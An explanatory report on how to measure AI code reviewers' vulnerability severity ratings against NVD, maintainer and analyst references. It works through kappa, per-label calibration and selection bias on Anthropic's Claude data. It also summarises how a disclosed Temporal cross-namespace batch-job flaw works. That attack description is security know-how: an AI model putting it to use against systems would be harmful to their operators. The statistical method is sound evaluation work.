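These predictions cover only flaws with conflicting scores, and assume that the CNA has a single type and that both sources name the same weakness. Every 50 words of description would add about 0.1 to each prediction. The regression fits an earlier study's conclusion that the NVD generally scores higher than CNAs better than it fits the paper's own summary, even though the paper dismisses that conclusion as misleading. The regression explains only about 12% of the variation, so it can't predict much about any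 single flaw.

NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Tenable Network Security, Inc. as of 08/27/2025* (2025) lists the NVD's and Tenable's vectors for 40 flaws. Tenable is a security company that is also a CNA. Under the CVSS formula, the NVD's score is higher for 14 flaws, Tenable's is higher for eight, and 18 are tied. The NVD's score puts nine flaws in a higher severity band than Tenable's does, and three in a lower one. One of those three, CVE-2024-9148, drops from 9.6 to 6.1 because NVD staff judged the leaked information to be non-critical and found no effect on availability.

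CNAs also score some flaws too high. Cross-site scripting always requires some action by the victim, and leaving this out of the score makes a flaw look easier to exploit and raises its score. In *Who to Trust?*, Baines checked older NVD data for this error on behalf of VulnCheck, a company that sells corrected scores. The main scores, nearly all from NIST, had the error for 111 of 12,969 flaws (0.9%). The secondary scores, which came from CNAs, had it for 346 of 2,091 (16.5%).

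The pattern can also change over time. RogoLabs' *How They Disagree*, which compares the NVD with GitHub's advisory database, reports that which source gives higher scores has changed. Anyone correcting for a source's known tendency to score high or low should measure it on the CNAs and years in their own data.

### Assuming the worst when details are missing

Much of the NVD's tendency to give higher scores comes from its stated policy, explained in the first section, of filling gaps in a record with the worst plausible answer. In the Tenable comparison, NVD staff changed 26 metric answers in the direction that raises the score, and for 21 of them they cited missing information, such as "No limiting factors for availability listed". NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 07/10/2026* (2026) shows the same kind of change to scores from HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties.

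The NVD usually assumes the worst case, but Scope is an exception. Six times, when the Tenable records didn't make clear whether the damage crossed a security boundary, NVD staff assumed that it did not, which lowers the score.

Stenberg has collected the best-known complaints about the NVD's severity scores. *NVD makes up vulnerability severity levels*, on daniel.haxx.se, describes a memory error that curl's team rated medium, partly because an attacker would have only a very short moment to use it. The NVD gave it 9.8. In another case on daniel.haxx.se, curl could reuse an old connection after the user had changed a setting that controls which access rights to pass on. Curl's team rated this flaw low, and the NVD rated it 9.8. After Stenberg complained, the NVD cut the score to 7.2. He then proposed two changes that would have brought it to 4.4. The NVD accepted one, which left the score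 at 5.9, and asked for public documentation before considering the other. Stenberg replied that the source code was already public.

CISA lowered its 9.1 score even faster. Stenberg submitted a correction suggesting 5.3, and within ninety minutes CISA changed the score to 3.4, which is in the low band that curl had originally chosen.

One maintainer chose these cases, and his project, curl, contributed to the problem. Curl refuses to publish CVSS scores, so CISA supplied the missing ones. Stenberg also acknowledges that HackerOne, then curl's CNA, may have failed to pass on some of the project's severity levels. And he overstates the limits of the formula when he writes that a low score seems impossible. His own 4.4 vector rates the leak of information as High, and changing that to Low would bring the score down to 2.2. Still, one score the NVD published fell from 9.8 to 5.9 after two rounds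 of email, so the original was not a reliable reference.

Other people have reasons to prefer a high rating. Some projects pay people more for finding more severe flaws, as curl did in early 2025. Zhang and the other researchers suggest that this is why CNAs run by bug bounty companies often differ from the NVD on impact. If so, their scores should be high, but the regression shows that these CNAs score about the same as the rest after accounting for other factors. This data therefore doesn't show that the incentive inflates published scores.

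Security scanners spread high scores even when their makers don't intend to inflate them. Many match a program's version number to the CVE list and raise an alarm if the score is above a threshold. According to daniel.haxx.se, some companies have contracts that require them to deal with such alarms within a set number of days, and some users have deleted parts of their operating system to silence them. A commenter there who builds scanning software found curl's own rating in curl's data files but not in the central CVE record, so a scanner that relies on the central record would get only the outside score.

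Worst-case scoring makes sense for a public database because the people assigning scores don't know each reader's setup. Readers can lower a high score if their setup blocks the attack, but those with unusually exposed setups can't tell when a low score rests on an assumption that doesn't hold for them. CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes base scores as worst-case severity for no particular system, and strongly recommends that users add information about current threats and their own environment.

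Experts can also miss what an attacker might do. Another commenter on Stenberg's blog pointed to a 2016 post in which Stenberg criticised Red Hat for rating a flaw as moderate. The flaw let an attacker write a single byte out of place, and someone had used it to take complete control of a system.

The defence works only if readers make the adjustment, and a scanner with a fixed threshold doesn't. *On NVD Users’ Attitudes, Experiences, Hopes and Hurdles* (Wunder, Corona and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 71 people and found that they consult the NVD regularly and that it often helps them make decisions, though some found its CVSS ratings incomprehensible. Worst-case scoring is reasonable as a cautious public default, but it is a poor reference for an AI reviewer, because a model that also scores missing information as the worst case will match the NVD on exactly the flaws where both ratings are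 guesses.

### Maintainers and hired analysts

Firefox gives a different picture from the curl cases, which suggest that maintainers rate low and are usually right. *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources* (Croft, Babar and Li, 2021) covers 2,455 Firefox bug reports from a ten-year period. Each flaw had up to three severity ratings, from the original bug report, Mozilla's security team and the NVD. The three orderings were only weakly correlated.

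For ten flaws that Mozilla fixed in one release, the researchers ranked each source's ratings from most to least severe. All three sources agreed on two of the ten. Mozilla's security team put two flaws in its most severe group that the NVD put in its least severe group. So a vendor's experts don't always understate a flaw's severity.

The first bug reports were a worse guide because, across the whole dataset, they often left severity out or rated it lower than Mozilla's security team did later. "The maintainer's rating" can therefore mean a quick label on a new bug or the considered view of a security team, and only the second is worth using as a reference. Maintainers also have a stake in the rating, since a critical one brings urgent work and bad publicity. The best protection is to ask for their reasons. For example, curl explained that the attack needs a narrow window of time, which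 an outsider can check against the code.

Hired analysts have no stake in the project's reputation, but their employer may have something to sell. ITPro's *Security experts claim the CVE program isn't up to scratch anymore* reports a review by Sonatype, a software security company, which judged that NVD scores overstated severity in 62% of cases and understated it in 34%. When Sonatype moved a flaw to a different severity band, the new band was lower 83% of the time. This tendency to overstate severity fits the other evidence. The implied error rate of 96% is hard to accept, because individual analysts often disagree and Sonatype counted its own answer as correct.

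### After NIST's change of April 2026

The NVD often no longer provides an independent score for new flaws. Since April 15, 2026, NIST has routinely scored only priority records that arrive without a CNA score, although anyone can request a score by email. NIST had added details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't keep up. It also moved its backlog of CVEs published before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.

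*Two Months In* (Bos, 2026) reports that of 13,441 CVEs published between April 15 and June 15, NIST selected 8,342 for analysis and finished 6,759. Only 2,645, about 20% of those published, received a NIST vector. According to Poleg's *Share of published vulnerabilities NVD has rated*, the NVD's coverage fell from over 90% in early 2024 to about an eighth by August 2026.

This creates two problems for using the NVD as a reference. The flaws it still scores are an unusual selection, weighted towards software that the US government depends on and records that arrived without a score. Where the CNA's score is the only one, there is no second score to check it against. Some records have neither, and Socket reports that only 88.4% of CNA records from February to August 2025 included a severity score.

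The same shift makes recent agreement between CNAs and the NVD look higher than it is. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* reports that 48% of CNAs had a median of at least one differing metric before February 2025, but only 16% did from then until March 2026. Both figures count a flaw as full agreement if the CNA scored it and the NVD did not. When the NVD scores a smaller share of flaws, measured agreement therefore rises even if nobody's judgment has changed.

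Part of the improvement may still be real, because descriptions of ten words or fewer fell from over 20% of the cases studied to 2.4%, and longer descriptions leave less to guess. Checking this would require repeating the comparison using only flaws that both sources had scored.

### Whether severity predicts exploitation

Real attacks are an attractive reference because nobody has to judge how bad a flaw is. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) tested several scoring systems on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. Thirteen of the flaws were in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of flaws that attackers have used.

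CVSS scored 12 of the 13 flaws at 7.0 or higher, but it also scored more than half of all 600 that high. The paper doesn't give the exact number. If it was just over 300, chance alone would put six or seven of the 13 that high, and 12 would be a strong result. If it was 500, chance would put about 11 there, and 12 would be barely better than chance. Either way, fewer than 4% of the flaws that CVSS rated high or critical were in the catalogue, so a high score is a very poor forecast of an attack, though it may indicate somewhat higher odds of one.

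CVSS was never meant to forecast whether attackers will exploit a flaw. Koscinski and colleagues treat it as a forecast when they argue that all 13 exploited flaws should have scored above 9 because attackers were using them. Attackers can exploit a flaw that does moderate damage, often as one step in a longer attack, without making the flaw itself more damaging.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also run by FIRST, is meant to forecast the probability that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. Koscinski and colleagues looked up 1,226 flaws in CISA's catalogue and found that only 19.9% had ever had an EPSS probability of 50% or more before CISA listed them. They conclude that EPSS is unreliable. The figure shows that EPSS gives little warning of most attacks, but not whether its probabilities are well calibrated. Testing calibration would mean taking every flaw that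 EPSS gave a 10% chance, including those that nobody attacked, and measuring what share of them attackers used within 30 days.

Exploitation has further drawbacks as a reference for AI reviewers. The catalogue includes only attacks that someone noticed, and attackers choose targets partly by how widely people use the software. If a reviewer catches a flaw before release, outsiders never get the chance to attack it, so the flaw has no exploitation record.

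### Matching the reference to the use

The right reference depends on the decision that the rating will inform.

| Use of the AI reviewer's rating | Most suitable reference | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to fix first in a company's own code | Staff who know where the software runs and what data it holds | Measures risk as well as severity |
| Reporting flaws to an open-source project | The project's security team, with reasons | May have an interest in a lower rating |
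| Checking whether the reviewer applies CVSS correctly | Hired analysts with access to the code, compared metric by metric | Expensive, so the sample will be small |
| Meeting a rule that depends on public scores | Whichever source the rule names | The score may not exist |
| Comparing several AI reviewers | One source for all of them | The ranking may change with another source |
| Forecasting attacks | Records of exploitation | Doesn't test severity |

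The situation in the fourth row is already causing problems. According to Bos, FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, requires providers to use NIST's CVSS score, but most new flaws now lack one.

Whoever supplies the reference rating should know at least as much about the flaw as the AI reviewer does. If the reviewer has read the whole repository and the NVD analyst has read only two sentences, a disagreement may well be the analyst's mistake. The reference should also be independent of the reviewer's label. In the comparison of CNAs with the NVD, the odds of a difference were about eight times as high when the CNA published first as when the NVD did, and 2.7 times as high for vendors. This may be because many CNAs copy a score the NVD has already published. Analysts could copy an AI reviewer's label in the same way, so they should rate each flaw before seeing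 the label.

If the budget allows only public ratings, it is better to use two references, one that tends to rate high and one that tends to rate low, than to use one. An AI rating above both the NVD's worst case and the maintainer's view is probably too high, and one below both is probably too low. This comparison can't show whether a rating between them is wrong, and sometimes the range between them includes almost every possible rating. Until CISA corrected its score for the curl flaw, the two references ran from low to critical, so the only rating outside that range was "none".

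## How to measure the ratings, worked on 1,868 findings

To measure an AI reviewer's severity ratings, a team draws a sample of findings from every severity band and has people rate them without seeing the AI's label. The team then tabulates the pairs of ratings, calculates a few statistics, and runs the AI again to see whether its labels stay the same. Anthropic (2026) published a table large enough to calculate every statistic. As of November 2, 2026, it compared severity ratings by Claude models with those by outside security firms for 1,868 flaws in open-source software. The table is a by-product of a bug-reporting programme, not a designed experiment, and its weaknesses come mostly from how the flaws were sampled and rated.

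### Drawing the sample

The sample should come from everything the AI reported, before anyone decides which findings deserve a bug report. It should include the same number of randomly chosen findings from each severity band, because a plain random sample leaves too few in the rare bands. Claude rated only 34 of the 1,868 flaws low, so a random 200 would include about four of them. With 100 findings per band, the share of labels that the raters uphold has a margin of error of at most about ten percentage points, at 95% confidence. Halving that margin takes about four times as many findings.

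Sampling equal numbers of findings from each severity band distorts the overall agreement figure, because rare labels then count as much as common ones. Weighting each band's result by its share of all the findings the AI reported corrects this. Results for a single band need no adjustment.

Raters also need a "this isn't a real flaw" option. Without it, some will mark a false alarm as low severity, and the AI reviewer's mistake about whether the flaw exists will look like a mistake about its severity.

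### Hiding the AI's label

People who see a suggested answer tend to adopt it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much this can raise a model's score. They had crowdworkers tag 200 quotes from community conversations about COVID-19 by theme, with five people per quote, and graded GPT-4's tags against the majority's. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's tags that were right with the share of the right tags it found. The same GPT-4 tags scored 0.47 against the tags of people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against the tags of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

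Security analysts who reproduce a flaw have more evidence than crowdworkers sorting quotes, so the effect on them is probably smaller. But medical researchers take the problem seriously even when the assessors are experts. Under the *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, authors should state whether the people applying the reference standard knew the result of the test under study, because knowing it can make the test look more accurate than it is.

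In Anthropic's programme, Claude rates each finding when it first analyses it, before any outside review, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), so the firms can't have influenced its rating. Anthropic doesn't say whether the firms saw that rating, so it could have influenced theirs. Three flaws on the dashboard's public list have the severity in their titles, such as "Critical vulnerability (cvss 9.8)". If Claude wrote those titles before the review, the analysts read its rating in the first line of the report. Anyone setting up a blind test should remove the label, the CVSS vector and words like "critical" from the title and the text.

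The raters should also work from the same written definitions as the AI, and record a CVSS vector where the ratings use CVSS. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, notes that Anthropic publishes no CVSS metrics for its findings, so Claude and the firms may have applied different standards. With vectors, a team can trace each disagreement to a particular judgment. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of how language models score bug bounty reports, records whether each rating is wrong and in which direction. Where the model gave its reasons, the study also records which metric it got wrong.

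Finally, a second person should rate at least part of the sample, because the only fair comparison for the AI is how closely two people agree on these same flaws. Anthropic's table combines ratings from six firms, so a strict firm and a lenient one could partly cancel out.

### Counting the pairs

The table below groups the findings by Claude's label (rows) and the firms' label (columns).

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total |
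|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |
| Total | 189 | 1,222 | 402 | 55 | 1,868 |

The diagonal from 170 to 27 contains the findings that the firms and Claude rated the same. The firms rated findings to the right of it lower than Claude did, and findings to the left higher.

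### Overall agreement

Exact agreement is the share of findings on the diagonal:

- Exact agreement = (170 + 1,079 + 367 + 27) ÷ 1,868 = 1,643 ÷ 1,868 = 88.0%

Another 186 findings are one band off. Counting those as agreement too gives 97.9%.

Both figures are less impressive when compared with those of a script that labels every finding "high" without reading any code. The firms rated 1,222 of the 1,868 findings high, so the script would match them 65.4% of the time. It would be within one band 97.1% of the time, because only the 55 low findings are further away. Claude's 97.9% agreement within one band is therefore almost no evidence of skill. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reports agreement within one point for essay scores, partly because weighted kappa (explained below) can mislead when scores bunch together. The ratings in Anthropic's table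 also bunch together, which makes agreement within one band nearly useless as well.

Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. If Claude and the firms each kept their totals for each label but assigned the labels at random, both would choose "critical" for (302 ÷ 1,868) × (189 ÷ 1,868) = 1.6% of findings. The same calculation gives 39.5% for high, 4.7% for medium and 0.1% for low. The unrounded figures add up to a chance agreement of 45.8%.

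- Kappa = (exact agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)
- Kappa = (0.880 − 0.458) ÷ (1 − 0.458) = 0.78

The kappa between Claude and the firms was about 0.78, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.80. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Exact agreement on one set of flaws also can't be compared with exact agreement on another, because the rate expected by chance differs. Two random pickers would match on 46% of Anthropic's findings, which is higher than the 41% agreement among human raters in the 2024 survey, partly because the survey ratings were spread more evenly across the bands.

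Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label dominates. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of a label that covers 95% of the items. Two raters would then agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% would give a kappa slightly below zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the kappa paradox. A reviewer could get a lower kappa on a codebase where nearly every flaw is medium, even if it rates as well as before. Publishing the whole table is safest, because readers can then see the mix of labels and calculate whatever they need.

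Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally, while quadratic weighted kappa weights each one by the square of the number of bands between the two ratings. A one-band disagreement therefore has a weight of 1, a two-band disagreement 4 and a three-band disagreement 9. In the table, 186 findings are off by one band, 22 by two and 17 by three.

- Observed penalty = 186 × 1 + 22 × 4 + 17 × 9 = 427
- Penalty expected by chance, from the row and column totals = 1,594
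- Quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − 427 ÷ 1,594 = 0.73

Weighted kappa is usually higher than plain kappa when most disagreements are small. Here it is lower because of 17 findings that one side rated critical and the other rated low. They make up under 1% of the findings but more than a third of the penalty. Without them, weighted kappa would be 0.82.

Those 17 deserve a closer look before anyone trusts either number. One side may have misunderstood the flaw, or the firm may have decided that the project doesn't treat that kind of attack as a security problem. The ratings differ by two or more bands on only 39 findings in the table, so an expert could read every one.

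### Which way the errors lean

Agreement figures don't show whether a reviewer's ratings are too high or too low. Claude rated 169 findings higher than the firms did and 56 lower, so it overstated severity about three times as often as it understated it.

The signed error expresses the same information as a single average. Each finding scores the number of bands by which Claude's label is above the firm's, with a minus sign if it is below. The labels are 217 bands too high and 64 too low in total, a net of 153, or +0.08 of a band per finding. This small average doesn't show where the errors are. Of the 169 overstatements, 132 are findings Claude labeled critical. Among the findings it gave the other three labels, Claude was too low on 56 and too high on 37.

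Some of this is unavoidable because critical and low are the ends of the scale, so those labels can be wrong in only one direction. Most findings in the table are also high, so a rater who makes random mistakes will label some of them critical and some medium. The firms moved 110 of Claude's critical findings down to high and 33 of its medium findings up to high.

The findings that the firms rated high allow a fairer test, since Claude could rate those too high or too low. It rated 110 of them critical and 33 medium. Of the findings that the firms rated medium, it rated 31 too high and four too low. The table's layout therefore doesn't fully explain Claude's tendency to rate too high, at least for the findings the table covers.

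Claude's lean isn't uniform, so a reader can't correct it by moving every label down a band. If a team moved all 302 of Claude's critical labels down to high, the number matching the firms' ratings would fall from 170 to 110, because the firms agreed with most of those critical labels.

### The share of each label upheld

A developer who receives a finding marked critical needs to know how often Claude's critical labels are correct, rather than how often Claude is right overall. Dividing the diagonal count in each row by the row total gives this rate for each label. For severity labels, this is the closest thing to a forecaster's calibration test.

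| Claude's label | Findings | Upheld by the firms | 95% interval | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 56% | 51% to 62% | n/a | 132 |
| High | 1,128 | 96% | 94% to 97% | 14 | 35 |
| Medium | 404 | 91% | 88% to 93% | 35 | 2 |
| Low | 34 | 79% | 63% to 90% | 7 | n/a |

The firms lowered 44% of Claude's critical labels, the ones people respond to most urgently. The overall agreement rate is much higher, at 88%, because 60% of the findings are in the high row, where Claude and the firms almost always agree. Someone who saw only the overall rate would expect about one critical label in eight to be wrong.

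The critical label is still very informative. The firms rated 280 of the 302 findings that Claude labeled critical (93%) as at least high, and Claude gave that label to 170 of the 189 findings that the firms considered critical (90%). Claude mainly has trouble telling critical flaws from high ones.

The 56% may not hold for another codebase, because it depends on how common critical flaws are. Suppose the firms' critical findings were half as common and Claude rated findings the same way. It would correctly label about 85 of them critical and still mislabel the same 132 less severe findings as critical. The share of critical labels upheld would drop to 85 ÷ 217, or 39%. A company with mature, well-tested code should expect a larger share of critical labels to be wrong than the table suggests.

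Which errors matter depends on what people do with the labels. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, from January 1, 2027, the company aims to publish details of critical and high flaws 30 days after reporting them and details of the others after 45 days, or sooner if a patch comes out. Confusing high with medium therefore changes the deadline, but confusing critical with high doesn't. When the ratings are merged into two groups, critical or high and everything lower, Claude and the firm agree on 1,773 of the 1,868 findings (94.9%), with a kappa of 0.86. Claude put 57 findings in the higher group that the firm put in the lower one, and the firm did the reverse for 38. A company that pages its engineers only for critical flaws would draw the line between critical and high, and would get a worse result from the same table.

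### Small counts

Three of the 34 findings that Claude rated low were critical according to the firms. That is 8.8%, but with so few findings the true rate could be very different. The usual textbook interval runs from −0.7% to 18.4%, and a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval behaves better when counts are small. With p as the observed share, n as the number of findings and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

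- Centre = (p + z² ÷ 2n) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n) = 0.130
- Half-width = z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n) = 0.100

The interval is about 3% to 23%, so a team that leaves low-rated findings unfixed might be skipping a critical flaw in anywhere from one in 33 of them to nearly one in four. The data can't narrow that range, and the two ends call for different policies.

Oddly, Claude's medium findings seem less likely to be critical than its low ones. The firms rated only two of 404 medium findings critical (interval 0.1% to 1.8%). The difference may arise because the low findings in the table are unusual. The programme gives priority to serious flaws, so a low finding may have reached a firm because somebody already suspected it was worse than its label.

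Showing that a dangerous error is rare takes a large sample. If raters check n findings rated low and none turns out to be critical, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 findings rated low, with no critical ones among them.

These intervals all assume that the findings are independent, which isn't quite true. Anthropic has reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, or about 7.5 per project. Flaws in one project often share a cause, and the same firm may have judged them similarly. With groups of that size, a correlation of just 0.1 between ratings in the same project would make the intervals more than a quarter wider. A team with the raw data can account for this by resampling whole projects instead of single findings.

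### How the choice of findings limits the table

Claude had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November 2. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. The table covers only the 1,868 findings, about 5% of the candidates, that a firm reviewed and that appear on Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger lists flaws that Anthropic has reported to maintainers or plans to report.

Comparing the table with an earlier count shows how much this matters. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported on 1,752 findings that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, confirmed 1,587 of them as real flaws and 1,094 of those, or 69%, as high or critical. In the November table, the same calculation gives 1,373 out of 1,430, or 96%.

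Better models can't fully explain the improvement. By May, reviewers had given ratings below high to 493 real flaws that Claude had rated high or critical. The November table contains only 57 such findings, so at least 436 are missing from it. A few may have been excluded because Anthropic reviewed them itself. Others may be duplicates, or firms may have raised their ratings. The rest are most likely missing because Anthropic prioritizes critical and high findings when it reports to maintainers, so a flaw that a firm had lowered to medium was less likely to enter the ledger.

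Putting just those 436 findings back would cut exact agreement from 88% to 71%, and the share of high and critical labels upheld at that level from 96% to 74%. The true figures could be higher than 71% and 74%, because thousands of other confirmed findings are also missing, and Claude and the firms may have agreed on many of them. Still, 88% describes the findings Anthropic chose to report and is probably too high for everything Claude found.

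Selection also hides cases where Claude rated a serious flaw too low. Medium and low labels made up 73% of all candidates in May but make up only 23% of the table. Claude therefore seems to underrate serious flaws only rarely, with a high or critical label on 1,373 of the 1,411 findings that the firms rated high or critical (97%). *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes the same problem in medicine, where doctors are more likely to verify a positive test than a negative one, so the test seems to miss fewer cases than it does.

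The firms gave 8.7% of the table's medium and low findings a high or critical rating. If that rate and the 96% held for all 23,019 candidates in May, Claude would have labeled only about 80% of the serious flaws high or critical. It would have labeled roughly 1,460 others medium or low, minus any false alarms. The 8.7% may be too high, because a finding that a firm raises to high is more likely to be reported. Only a random sample of the medium and low candidates would show the true rate.

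A different reference would change the results again. Maintainers put far fewer of these flaws in the top two severity bands than Claude did, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

### Running the AI again

Anthropic's table has one Claude rating per finding, so it can't show whether Claude would give the same label twice. A repeatability test has the AI rate each finding several times with the same code, model version, settings and instructions. The main result is the share of findings whose label changes. Exact agreement and kappa between pairs of runs can also measure repeatability, with one run in place of the human rater.

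If a reviewer's ratings change between runs, that limits how closely they can match anyone else's. When two runs give a finding different labels, at most one of them can match the firm's rating. So if the runs disagree on 10% of findings, their average exact agreement with the firms can't exceed 95%.

The most direct evidence on severity comes from Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*. Tenable's staff tested the model for a month and saw finding counts and severity rankings vary by as much as 30% between runs, even with identical prompts. Tenable sells conventional scanners that give the same output every time, and it doesn't explain how it calculated the 30%, so the figure is best taken as a warning that severity labels can change between runs.

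More detailed tests have looked at whether an AI reports the same flaws on each run, but not at how severe it thinks they are. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five Claude configurations on ten small JavaScript projects, five times each. Of the 158 findings that Snyk's own scanner also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs, while 80 of the 161 that the scanner didn't report appeared in only one. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) got a similar result from ten identical scans of the Pillow image library with GPT-5 mini. Each scan reported 125 to 147 findings, but the ten together reported 243 different ones, and only 56 appeared every time.

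A severity test therefore has to separate rerating findings from rescanning the code. Giving the AI the same written finding each time tests only its severity judgment. If it rescans the code instead, many findings will be missing from some runs and have no second label to compare. A full rescan is still worth doing because it shows what a customer would see.

The next test is to reword the input without changing any facts. Testers can reorder the paragraphs, swap in synonyms or rewrite the instructions, while keeping every detail about who can reach the flaw and what damage it does. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a language model to classify the security of 200 add-ons for AI agents. Repeating the same prompt changed 11 classifications (5.5%), and rewording it changed 18 (9.0%). In total, the classifications of 22 add-ons (11%) changed in at least one test. Setting the model's temperature,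 which controls randomness, to zero did not prevent these changes.

Stability also varies widely between models. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had models judge chatbot answers ten times each and found that the rate of changed verdicts ranged from 0.13% for one Claude model to between 5% and 10% for another. A vendor's figure for last year's model may be a poor guide to this year's, so the test should be repeated after every model update.

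If the labels vary between runs, taking the most common one can help a little. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three models judge, three times each, whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. The majority verdict was one to three percentage points more accurate than a single run. Turning off random sampling made each model give the same verdict every time, but its accuracy was slightly lower than the average for single runs with sampling on.

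Another check, which needs no human raters or second run, is whether an AI's CVSS vector, score and label agree. The CVSS formula gives the score from the vector, and the severity bands give the label from the score. Small models often fail this check. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), an untrained small model's label matched its own score only 37.0% of the time, and its score matched its own vector only 3.4% of the time. Software can do both calculations, so a reviewer has no reason to leave them to the model.

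Passing all of these tests doesn't make a rating correct. One project that Tal and colleagues used contains a function that looks like a database query but only prints the text and returns an empty list. Claude reported an SQL injection flaw there in all 25 runs, so this false finding would get a perfect score for repeatability.

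## What maintainers and outside analysts made of AI ratings

Anthropic published its first figure on severity in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports by hand. They gave the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of them and a rating within one band in 98%, so they disagreed on about 22 reports, including about four where the ratings were two or more bands apart.

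### From 198 reports to thousands of severe flaws

Anthropic wrote that if the result held for the remaining findings, it had over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that a claim about thousands of flaws relied on 198 manual reviews.

The 198 reviewed findings may not represent the rest, because Anthropic sent the contractors its highest-severity findings first. This is a bigger weakness than the number of reviews. A random sample of 198 would give a 95% interval of about 84% to 93% around the 89% figure, which is precise enough for a claim about thousands. Carlini and colleagues also don't give the number of reports in each severity band, so nobody can work out how much of the agreement would occur by chance.

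Some of the article's other evidence is weaker. It cites a flaw in the video library FFmpeg that Anthropic had described as not critical, which hardly shows that Anthropic inflates its ratings. It also states that Mythos couldn't exploit any of the flaws it found in the Linux kernel. That was true of attacks from outside the machine, but Anthropic reported nearly a dozen working attacks that start from an ordinary user account on it.

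In Anthropic's May update, 62.4% of the high or critical findings that reviewers had checked were real flaws of that severity. Anthropic applied this rate to all 6,202 such findings in open-source code and estimated nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. April's agreement rate would have given about 5,500, so it was too high for the wider set, but the May estimate still supports the claim of "thousands". The claim of over a thousand critical flaws has weaker support, because the May figures don't separate critical from high, and the firms upheld only 56% of Claude's critical labels in the later table of 1,868 findings.

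### Twenty-seven published flaws

A less flattering comparison, reported in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, covers 27 flaws that already had a public CVE. Echo, a software supply chain company, compiled the figures. The reference ratings came from the projects' maintainers and from independent CVSS scoring. Claude's ratings differed from them on 14 flaws and were higher on 13 of those.

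The article gives the totals for each band and a few individual cases, and only one full table fits all of them:

| Claude's rating | Reference: critical | Reference: high | Reference: medium | Reference: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| High | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Medium | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 27 |

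Claude's severity ratings matched exactly for 13 of the 27 flaws, or 48%. Labeling every flaw "high" would have matched 16. Kappa is about 0.16, so Claude's labels carried little information beyond the overall mix of bands. However, 25 of the 27 ratings were within one band.

Seven of the 13 overstatements were critical labels, which can be too high but never too low. Among the other 19 flaws, Claude rated six too high and one too low, a flaw in jq, a command-line tool for handling JSON data. The larger datasets also show more overstatement than understatement, though 19 flaws would be weak evidence on their own.

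Claude misjudged the severity of two flaws, in Temporal and MinIO, by more than one band. Help Net Security describes only these two in detail, so its examples show how the worst errors happened but may not be typical of the rest.

### Temporal: an optional service and an unknown ID

Temporal Server runs workflows, which are long sequences of tasks such as processing an order. One cluster of servers can run workflows for many teams or customers, and Temporal keeps them apart in "namespaces". The attack that Claude described, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026), works like this:

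1. A user submits a batch job, which applies an operation such as deletion to a set of workflows. The request identifies the namespace twice, by an ID and by a name.
2. The server checks that the ID belongs to the user's own namespace, but doesn't check the name.
3. The server carries out the operation in whichever namespace the name refers to, which can be somebody else's.
4. The request goes through an internal service that treats every caller as an administrator, so the service doesn't block it.

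Claude found the flaw by reading the code and rated it critical. When Anthropic sent the report, nobody had yet reproduced the attack on a running server.

Temporal rated the same flaw low, at 2.3 out of 10 under CVSS version 4.0. According to the description in NVD's *CVE-2026-5199 Detail*, an attacker must have an account with write access to a namespace on the victim's cluster and must know or guess the IDs of the victim's workflows. The operator must also have given the server's internal components authority across namespaces, for example by deploying the internal service in step 4.

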